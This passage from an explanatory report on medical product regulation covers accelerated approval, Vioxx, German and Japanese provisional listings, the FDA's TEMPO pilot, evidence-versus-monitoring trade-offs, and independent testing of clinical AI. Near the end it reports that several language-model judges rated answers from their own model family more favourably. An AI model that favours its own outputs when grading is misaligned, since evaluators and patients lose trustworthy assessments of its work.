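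In 2022 Medicare limited payment for aducanumab largely to patients in trials, and few people took it. Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial. A similar antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, so the surrogate may have some value. But a surrogate that works for one drug does not prove that another drug helps, and we will probably never know whether aducanumab did.

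Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, in the same law that authorised predetermined change control plans. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. These changes address the programme's two weaknesses, late trials and slow withdrawals, though most of the trials they cover have not yet produced results.

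### Vioxx

Accelerated approval deliberately leaves a question open, but regulators thought they had the answer when they approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx through the ordinary process in May 1999. The drug was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found that those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on an older drug, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

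The FDA could not order a company to change a drug's label, so it negotiated with Merck over a warning for Vioxx until April 2002. It also could not require a new safety trial of a drug that already had ordinary approval. A trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel eventually showed the cardiovascular risk. Of about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

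Heart attacks are common at the age when many people take painkillers for arthritis, so researchers needed a comparison group to confirm even a harm this large.

A 2007 law gave the FDA the power to require a company to study a serious risk after a drug's approval, order label changes and fine companies that do not comply. The law also required the agency to build a system for searching the health records of 100 million people for signs of harm. Such a system works fairly well for drugs because pharmacy bills show who took what and when, but a patient's record may not show that software read a scan, let alone which version. For devices, the FDA could already order studies after sale, as it did for metal-on-metal hips, but only for certain moderate- and high-risk products.

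### Provisional listing in Germany and Japan

Germany applied deferred proof to software with a law passed in December 2019. Doctors can prescribe an approved health app, and public insurers must pay for it. To enter the official directory, an app needs a CE mark as a low-risk device (originally class I or IIa) and must meet rules on safety, data protection and ease of use. Its maker must also show that it improves patients' health or the way they receive care. A maker without that proof can apply for a provisional listing if it has early data and an evaluation plan from an independent institute. The maker then has 12 months to finish a comparative study, with a possible extension of another 12. If the maker misses the deadline or the study fails, the app loses its place in the directory.

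By the autumn of 2023, according to the national association of public insurers, 55 apps had entered the directory. Only about a fifth had shown a benefit when they entered, and six had left the list. The insurers object that makers set their own price for the first year, so the public pays in full for apps that may not work. The objection is fair, but the German scheme ends an app's listing if the maker doesn't prove a benefit by a short deadline, a rule that accelerated approval lacked for 30 years.

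In 2023, Japan announced a two-step approval for medical software. A maker can get a first approval for a limited claim once the evidence suggests that the product works. It then collects data from ordinary use to support a second approval for a fuller claim. The maker cannot advertise the larger benefit before demonstrating it.

An older Japanese scheme for regenerative medicine, which grants time-limited approvals, illustrates the danger. In 2015 Japan approved HeartSheet, a patch of muscle cells for people with heart failure, after a study of seven patients. The company had five years to confirm the benefit and later received an extension. In July 2024 a government panel concluded that the company had not confirmed it. By then, patients had been able to get the unproven treatment for nearly nine years.

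### TEMPO

The FDA has started its own scheme, the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes pilot (TEMPO), which lets a company provide a digital device to patients for a use the agency has not authorised and collect data on how it performs. The FDA does this through enforcement discretion: the legal requirement still applies, but the agency chooses not to enforce it. This avoids the problem that stopped the Pre-Cert pilot, which needed powers the FDA did not have.

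The pilot works together with ACCESS, a Medicare payment programme that started in July 2026 and rewards measurable improvement in patients with chronic conditions. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* sets out who can enter. The maker must be based in the United States, and the device must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision without posing a potential for serious risk. It also has to address one of these groups of conditions:

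- early heart, kidney and metabolic risk, such as high blood pressure, obesity or prediabetes;
- established disease of the same kind, such as diabetes or chronic kidney disease;
- chronic muscle or joint pain;
- depression or anxiety.

The FDA plans to accept up to about ten makers in each group. It began receiving statements of interest on 2 January 2026 and asks some applicants for more information. They may need to supply data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, and reasonable grounds to expect that patients could benefit. The agency also suggests a plan to limit risks, goals for patient outcomes, a method of statistical analysis, and interim reports, for example every six months. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*, the FDA has not specified how much evidence a maker needs to be accepted or how strong that evidence must be.

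The exemption covers only patients treated under ACCESS. The FDA expects makers to apply for authorisation eventually, using the data they have collected, but it negotiates the timetable with each company and has set no common deadline. If the FDA holds makers to their timetables, the deal postpones authorisation, although The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device* describes it as letting them skip authorisation in exchange for data.

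On 22 July the FDA (2026) named Dexcom as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices. Dexcom's Glucose Health Program combines glucose readings with AI-generated advice. It is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and may also lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose, in people with prediabetes. The FDA says in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether participating devices work for these uses.

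Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

| Company | Product | Intended patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose readings with AI-generated advice | People with, or at risk of, prediabetes and diabetes |
| SonderMind | Smartphone app used alongside therapy or medication | Adults of 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety |
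| Limbic | AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy | Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety |
| Cadence | Tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs | Adults with stage 2 hypertension |

The Limbic and Cadence products use generative AI, so patients can receive care from this kind of software before the FDA has any policy on it. The claim that none of the four poses a serious risk is also debatable. People with significant depression are sometimes suicidal, and too high a dose of a blood pressure drug can make an older person faint and break a hip. Clinician supervision helps, but clinicians may not be listening when a patient tells the voice agent something alarming.

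If companies report every six months, the first reports would come in around January 2027 at the earliest. How much they reveal will depend on what the companies compare their patients with. The FDA's list of suggested information includes performance goals and a statistical plan, but not a control group.

Without one, even a useless product can seem to work. Doctors tend to enrol patients whose blood pressure is unusually high that day, and the next reading will on average be closer to normal. This is regression to the mean, and its size is easy to estimate. If *r* is the correlation between two readings from the same patient, then:

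expected fall = (1 − r) × (average of those enrolled − average of all eligible patients)

If eligible patients average 145, those who enrol average 165, and the correlation between first and second readings is 0.7, the second reading will average 159, a fall of six points, even if the software has no effect. A company whose goal was a five-point fall would meet it. Randomly assigning patients to start either at once or six months later, and comparing the two groups, would remove the problem at little cost.

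### Should the FDA trade proof for monitoring?

TEMPO is small and limited to products that the FDA considers low-risk. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency raises the broader possibility of authorising generative AI devices with "greater premarket uncertainty" about their benefits and risks, and relying more on monitoring afterwards. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA has in mind that a maker could repeat the premarket benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising.

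Innolitics, a firm paid to help get AI devices through FDA review, makes the most enthusiastic case for accepting less evidence before launch in exchange for monitoring afterwards. A premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch. A small company has to pay for the study before the product has earned anything, and some run out of money first. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics told the FDA in 2024 that its nightly tests, which use artificial cases suited to each hospital, could justify requiring less premarket evidence.

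For a product that changes every month, this is largely right. But nightly tests, repeated benchmarks and drift checks only show whether the software still performs as it did at launch, not whether it was any good then. An image reader that finds harmless cancers would pass a nightly test for years. Innolitics also points out that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. That is probably true, but it means the FDA would be giving up premarket evidence in return for monitoring it would mostly get without the exchange.

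Review of real outputs by clinicians is more informative, but slow when errors are rare. Take a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, until an update raises the rate to 2%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real change, reviewers comparing the two periods would need:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300 conversations from each

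At 200 reviews a month, finding the increase would take almost a year. If the chatbot had 10,000 conversations a month, it would have given nearly 1,200 extra pieces of dangerous advice by then. The maker could find the increase sooner by reviewing more conversations, or by having software pick out suspicious ones for doctors to read. The maker would still need a good estimate of the original error rate, which requires premarket testing.

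Lenz notes that existing FDA guidance on the riskier devices already allows data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept this. If the FDA accepted such data for generative AI, makers of other devices would probably ask for the same treatment. The agency might also need new powers to make monitoring compulsory.

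Those powers matter because lighter premarket demands and stronger monitoring after release have different supporters. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, warned the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements for performance monitoring" could harm safety and innovation. AdvaMed prefers existing quality rules, applied according to risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants evidence and postmarket controls in proportion to risk, and warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful products. Each position is reasonable on its own. But if the FDA relaxed its premarket demands and could not require monitoring, it would have less evidence before release and very little afterward to make up for it.

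Hospitals and ethicists doubt that regulators can rely more on monitoring yet. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association sees gaps in how AI devices are monitored after deployment. Kellie Owens, the ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomes the FDA's attention to monitoring because current standards are looser than they should be. In her experience, vendors do not always keep their products working well. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to rely heavily on updates from the companies.

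### Release or wait?

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Imagine a product that either works or does harm, and a trial that will find out which. The regulator can release it now, while the trial runs, or wait for the result. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the product works;
- *B* be the benefit per year if it does;
- *H* be the harm per year if it does not, in the same units as *B*, such as lives;
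- *T* be the length of the trial in years;
- *L* be the further delay before a failed product is out of use.

If the product works, releasing it now gives patients *T* extra years of benefit. If it does not, patients suffer the harm during the trial and for *L* years more. Early release therefore pays if:

p × B × T > (1 − p) × H × (T + L)

Suppose a product has an even chance of working, *B* and *H* are both 10 lives a year, the trial lasts two years, and withdrawal takes another three. The expected gain from early release is 0.5 × 10 × 2, or 10 lives. The expected loss is 0.5 × 10 × 5, or 25 lives. Waiting is better, even though benefit and harm are equally likely and equally large each year. Early release would be better only if the chance of success exceeded 71%.

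The drug Makena stayed on the market for four years after its trial failed. Clinical AI should be quicker to withdraw, since a company can switch off software in a day. But without an order from a regulator, hospitals may keep using it, as many did with Epic's original sepsis model.

| Change to the example | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | Wait |
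| Withdrawal takes three months | 10 | 11.25 | Wait, but only just |
| The harm is 2 lives a year instead of 10 | 10 | 5 | Release |
| The chance that it works is 80% | 16 | 10 | Release |
| The benefit is 30 lives a year instead of 10 | 30 | 25 | Release |

The last row resembles AIDS in 1988. Patients had so much to gain and so little time that early release could be right even if withdrawal was slow. For a new image reader in a hospital that already has good radiologists, *B* is much smaller. Early release is also hard to justify for most drugs, since only about 7% of those entering phase 1 reach the market. With a 7% chance of success and the other figures unchanged, the gain would be 1.4 lives and the loss 46.5.

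Among other simplifications, the model assumes that everyone starts using the product at once. If use instead grew by a fifth of the eventual total each year, the expected loss in the first example would fall from 25 lives to 15, because fewer patients would have been exposed before the withdrawal. The gain would still be 10 in the long run, since a product that works would reach full use two years sooner. A slow rollout therefore makes early release safer, but in this example the expected loss would still exceed the gain.

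Another omission has the opposite effect and can make early release look better than it is. The model assumes that the trial takes the same time whether the regulator releases the product early or waits. If early release makes patients reluctant to join, so that a two-year trial takes six, the gain is still only the two years of use that waiting would have prevented, but the loss rises to 0.5 × 10 × 9, or 45 lives. If the trial never finishes, nobody discovers the failure, and the harm continues indefinitely.

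Products also don't divide neatly into good and bad. Many are just useless, and the harm is the money spent on them and the loss of any better treatment the patient would otherwise have had. A trial can produce a wrong result, and the software may improve during the trial. If companies can sell products without proof, they also have less reason to drop weak ones early, so *p* may fall for later products.

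### When deferred proof can be trusted

The model and the record of these schemes suggest several conditions for leaving proof until a product is in use. First, the possible harm should be small and patients should be able to recover from it. A sleep app that does nothing wastes some of the user's time, while an insulin adviser that miscalculates can kill a patient the same night. Second, early evidence should make success likely. Accelerated approval requires controlled evidence of an effect on a surrogate endpoint. For software, the equivalent would be shadow deployment and a small live study, which are small burdens compared with the harm they can prevent.

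The confirmatory study should also have begun, with a comparison group, before the product goes on general sale. Congress took 30 years to give the FDA the power to require this for drugs. The product should reach patients outside the study gradually, or only at sites that collect data, as TEMPO requires. Otherwise the maker loses both its incentive to finish the study and the people it needs to enrol.

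Permission should then end on a fixed date unless the maker has supplied the proof. This keeps the burden of proof on the maker, where the 1938 and 1962 laws put it. If the regulator has to prove failure before it can act, a company with a doubtful product can gain years by arguing, as Makena's maker did. Germany comes closest to meeting this condition. HeartSheet shows that a deadline is of little use if the regulator keeps extending it.

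| Scheme | Evidence before use | Deadline for the rest | If the proof does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval, 1992 rules | Controlled evidence on a surrogate | Agreed for each drug, often missed | FDA may begin a slow withdrawal |
| Accelerated approval since 2022 | The same, and the trial may have to be under way | Agreed for each drug, with reports every six months | FDA has a quicker procedure |
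| German health apps | CE mark, early data and an evaluation plan | 12 months, or 24 with an extension | The listing ends |
| TEMPO | Adequate safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit | Negotiated with each company | FDA can resume enforcing the rules |

Insurers can make a deadline for proof more effective by paying less until they have it. Medicare's coverage decision on aducanumab limited the drug's use far more quickly than the FDA could have by withdrawing approval.

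Patients should also know that a product is unproven. Congress has required consent in drug trials since the thalidomide episode, but under TEMPO, makers can ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. There may be practical reasons for this, since the programme resembles ordinary care more than research. But someone with depression who talks to an AI therapist every week would probably want to know that the FDA has not yet evaluated whether it works, and telling them takes almost no effort.

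## Who should run the tests?

In the TEMPO pilot, the companies that sell the products also collect the evidence on whether they work. Drug makers likewise design and pay for most of the trials that regulators rely on, and either run them or hire a firm to do so. This spares taxpayers the cost of testing drugs, most of which fail, but it gives control of the trial to a company that may earn billions from a good result.

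Several safeguards limit what the company can do with that control. The company must send the FDA its plan before a trial starts, so it cannot quietly change the main outcome later. The 2007 law that followed Vioxx also requires companies to enter most trials in a public registry and post the main results there. FDA inspectors visit hospitals and compare the company's data with patients' records. When the company applies for approval, it must submit failed trials as well as successful ones, and FDA statisticians can redo the analysis from data on individual patients.

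### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and several colleagues showed what doctors see without these safeguards. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from the FDA's files and searched medical journals for each trial.

| The FDA's reading | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
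| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 48 of the 51 trials published in journals (94%) appeared positive. The published reports made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Each drug beat placebo when Turner's team pooled all its trials, but a doctor who read every published article would still have overestimated how well the drugs worked.

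Reporting has since improved. Turner and others repeated the analysis in 2022 with four newer antidepressants and found that about half of the negative trials had appeared in journals as negative.

This problem is worse for clinical AI. A failed drug trial at least leaves a registry entry and hundreds of patients who took part, but a developer can test an algorithm on stored scans ten times in an afternoon, report the best result and leave no record of the other nine. The registration law does not cover most such tests.

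### A certifier paid by the maker

An outside examiner can still miss fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, chose and paid the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its technical file. TÜV's auditors announced their regular visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. Comparing the company's purchases of medical gel with the number of implants it sold could have exposed the fraud.

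French surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010, government inspectors visited the factory and found the industrial silicone. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. The company's founder went to prison. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old law placed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits or run their own tests on devices. A French appeal court nonetheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

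The 2017 Medical Device Regulation closed some of these gaps. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the product. National and European experts jointly vet the notified bodies, and a manufacturer must disclose earlier applications that another body refused. But the manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays its fee. This can weaken inspections even without corruption, because a body known for thorough inspections may lose customers to one that is easier to satisfy.

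In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment there to measure how much this arrangement can distort results. They randomly selected some of 473 factories for a different system, in which the researchers assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Regulators could do the same for clinical AI by charging makers a fee and assigning the tester.

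### How to flatter an algorithm

A developer can make software look better than it is without inventing any data, and sometimes without meaning to.

A developer can raise its product's test score by choosing easy cases. Suppose an AI image reader catches 98% of obvious tumours and 70% of subtle ones. On a test set of 60 obvious and 40 subtle tumours, its sensitivity is 87%. If the developer drops half of the subtle ones, perhaps because the images are blurred, the sensitivity rises to 91%.

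Another is to test on data the model has already seen. The memorised exam questions described earlier are one example, but it can also happen when one scan of a patient is in the training data and another scan of the same patient is in the test data.

The developer can also choose the alarm threshold after seeing the results. If the test set includes 100 ill patients, the developer can always adjust the threshold until the software flags 90 of them, then report a sensitivity of 90%. Other ill patients may have different scores, so the same threshold may not flag 90% of them.

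Reporting only the best site has a similar effect. If the software's true sensitivity is 80% at each of five hospitals, and each hospital tests it on 100 ill patients, the best of the five results will average about 85% by chance.

Whoever tests a language model must also choose how to mark its answers. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 roughly the first 40 words of difficult published cases. It scored 42% when the right diagnosis only had to appear among ten suggestions, but 12% when the right diagnosis had to come first. Scores also depend on the form of the question. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) cite research in which medical models' performance fell by 39% when they had to write an answer instead of picking one from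 a list.

If developers had to file a plan before opening the test data, they could not choose the threshold, the site or the marking scheme afterwards. A plan does less to stop them from testing on easy cases or cases similar to the training data. To prevent that, someone other than the developer has to hold the test data.

### The candidates

| Tester | Independence | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
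| Regulator | High, though open to political pressure | Can demand the maker's full results, but has few patient records of its own | Public money and fees, with too few expert staff |
| Accredited laboratory | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Needs hospitals to supply data and makers to supply software | Fees, probably from makers |
| Academic centre | Fairly high, unless it develops or invests in AI | Has detailed records, from patients who may be unusual | Grants or fees |
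| Hospital using the product | High, though staff may not want to admit a bad purchase | Has the right patients, but often cannot examine the software | Too high for many hospitals |

The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model shows that an academic centre can test a product independently, but nobody had asked for the study, and hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of hospitals, technology companies and others, wanted to make independent testing routine, and in late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* lists Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford among the planned hosts. Each laboratory would test products and publish the results on a standard card, which CHAI (2024) compared to a nutrition label.

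Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes how the plan failed. Biden administration officials had supported it because the FDA lacked staff and money. Critics, including the investment firm a16z, objected that companies such as Google and Microsoft had too much influence over CHAI and could use it to keep out start-ups. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that one Republican member of Congress saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". Companies also had reason to worry about showing their software to university hospitals that might develop competing products.

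In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, was meanwhile promising two working laboratories by the end of the year. He dropped the plan early in 2025 and later called it a misstep, saying hospitals cared more about monitoring the tools they already had than about testing new ones before buying them.

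CHAI certified a smaller project in which the company BeeKeeperAI uses a secure system to run heart failure algorithms on records from the Mount Sinai and Morehouse medical schools. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* notes that the project cannot show how well a product works on a given hospital's patients.

In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body. O'Neill also feared that start-ups would feel pressure to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Microsoft and Amazon left the group.

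The laboratories probably failed because nobody had to use them. European makers pay notified bodies because they cannot sell most devices without a certificate, whereas an American company had little reason to pay for a test it might fail. Politics hurt CHAI too, but Anderson had given up on the laboratories months before the political attack on it. CHAI's finances also raised the PIP problem, since some start-ups agreed to share revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee, on terms that neither side disclosed.

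Smaller schemes have taken its place. The American Heart Association is setting up a laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to test software that predicts heart disease. Fierce Healthcare reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched an AI certification open to any healthcare organisation. Certifying a hospital's procedures is useful but, like the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, it doesn't show that a particular product works.

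### Sealed test sets

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA revives part of CHAI's idea. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency asks whether qualified third parties could keep test data away from developers, run parts of the competency assessment, or judge the answers. It mentions two existing programmes as possible models. One accredits laboratories that test devices against recognised standards, and the other approves tools that makers can use to evaluate their devices.

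*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) explains that MedQA, a popular public benchmark, draws on the American medical licensing examination. Because MedQA is public, developers can train their software on it. With a sealed test set, the developer gives the tester a fixed version of its software, and the tester runs it a limited number of times and returns only the scores.

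Keeping test questions from the supplier is harder when a language model runs on the supplier's computers, because the tester has to send it every question. A contract can forbid the supplier from storing the questions, but the tester may have no way to check. Patient privacy causes a similar difficulty. Buckley and colleagues could not run one of their analyses on emergency department cases because they were not allowed to send the hospital's text to outside companies' systems.

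Accredited laboratories would still need inspections. In 2024, the FDA warned device makers that some of the outside laboratories they had hired had submitted test data that was fabricated or copied from other devices.

### Language models as judges

Most testers can't get enough of doctors' time to mark thousands of free-text answers, so researchers increasingly ask another language model to do it. Buckley and colleagues compared the marking of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, with that of doctors on five tasks. They used 9,217 scores that 11 doctors had given to answers by clinicians and AI models.

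| Task | Agreement between doctors | Best of the three models, compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Diagnosis in emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Reasoning about diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Diagnosis in difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

No model was the best judge on every task. On the reasoning task, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with doctors only 28 to 30% of the time. The same answers received an average score of 74% from Gemini, 59% from GPT-5 and 57% from Claude. If the pass mark were 70%, a product could pass with Gemini as the judge and fail with either of the others, so a developer allowed to choose the judge could pick the most lenient one.

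The researchers then trained a smaller open model, PrecepTron, on doctors' marks from 2 to 46 cases per task. It matched or exceeded the agreement between doctors on three of the five tasks and reached 61% on the reasoning task. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new marking by doctors. A hospital can run it on its own computers, so patient data stays within the hospital.

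These percentages are somewhat generous, because on the two diagnosis tasks a judge "agreed" if it came within one point on a five-point scale. Doctors gave the difficult published cases 88% of full marks on average, so a judge that awarded everybody four out of five would often have agreed with them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

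If a judge and a doctor agree on 88% of answers and chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70.

Philipp and colleagues used kappa, a measure of agreement, to test nine AI judges on German medical questions. Ten doctors and the nine judges marked answers that five language models had written to 3,800 questions. On the 200 questions that every doctor marked, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the doctors' majority view. Individual doctors averaged 0.709 when each was compared with the other nine, so the model was nearly as good. The weakest judge had a kappa of 0.327.

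In the German study, four of the five models that had written answers rated their own more favourably than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. This could be favouritism, but a model that marks all answers leniently would show the same pattern. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. The German team used mostly smaller models on their lowest reasoning settings, which may explain the difference. Until researchers settle the matter, testers should not use a model to mark its own answers or those of other models in its family.

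The AI judges also rarely declined to mark an answer on grounds of uncertainty. The typical doctor declined to mark about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and another of the strongest AI judges never declined.

When dangerous answers are rare, a judge can agree with doctors on nearly everything and still miss all of them. Testers therefore need to know how many bad answers a judge catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags, which they can learn by having doctors mark a random sample. They can then correct the judge's count:

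true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of bad answers caught − false-flag rate)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad answers, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 8% of a chatbot's answers. The chatbot's true error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%, less than half the flagged rate. This calculation works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the new product as on the sample used to measure the judge's accuracy.

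Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper would hold AI judges to the same standard as human ones, so a judge would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Independent ownership may not be enough, because two companies' models can learn the same misconception from the same text, and then the judge will approve the error. Similarly, PrecepTron copies the preferences of the doctors who trained it, including any leniency. Doctors should still write the marking scheme and check a sample of the marks.

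### Hospitals that cannot afford to test

Even with a perfect national test, each hospital would still have to find out whether a product works on its own patients. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. An executive at a company that sells monitoring software described health systems moving from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300. Her company benefits if the problem sounds large, but a hospital that struggles to check five tools is unlikely to be able to check 300.

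Small hospitals could share the work. Ten hospitals with 50 sepsis cases a year each could collect the 196 cases needed to test an alert in about five months, while one hospital alone would need about four years. Pooled results could hide poor performance at one hospital, so each would still need to check that its own data reach the software correctly and run the alert in shadow deployment for a few weeks.

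Makers could pay for this as a condition of sale, while the hospitals keep control of the data and results. That would fit the view of the provider groups in Vaidya's report, who want makers to be responsible for how their products perform. The FDA has not taken a side. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency asks how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies.

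### When is a test research?

A hospital that tries out an alert on its wards is experimenting on patients in the everyday sense, but American law may not count this as research. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for ethics boards, uses the federal definition of research, which is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A hospital's efforts to improve its own care generally don't meet this definition and need no ethics review, unless the hospital intends to apply the lessons more widely. If a project counts as research on people and poses more than minimal risk, the full ethics board must review it.

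Ethics review can focus on the wrong projects. A hospital that turns on a sepsis alert in every ward, hoping to improve care, may not need review. A hospital that turns it on in a randomly chosen half of its wards and plans to publish the results probably does, although it exposes fewer patients and is more likely to notice harm. Even shadow deployment can count as research on people, because it uses identifiable records.

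Ethics boards have good reason to review live tests, because someone has to decide whether staff should act on a hidden alarm, when to stop the test, and what to tell patients. These questions arise whether or not the hospital calls the project research, so the depth of review should depend on the risk to patients. A quick review for low-risk evaluations would also give hospitals less reason to avoid calling them research.

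The label also affects what other hospitals learn. Staff who have called a project quality improvement may hesitate to publish it, because publication suggests that they were seeking general knowledge from the start. If the alert failed, another hospital could then buy it without knowing. Hospitals could prevent this by entering every live evaluation in a public registry before it starts, as drug companies must, and posting the result whether or not an ethics board reviewed the evaluation.
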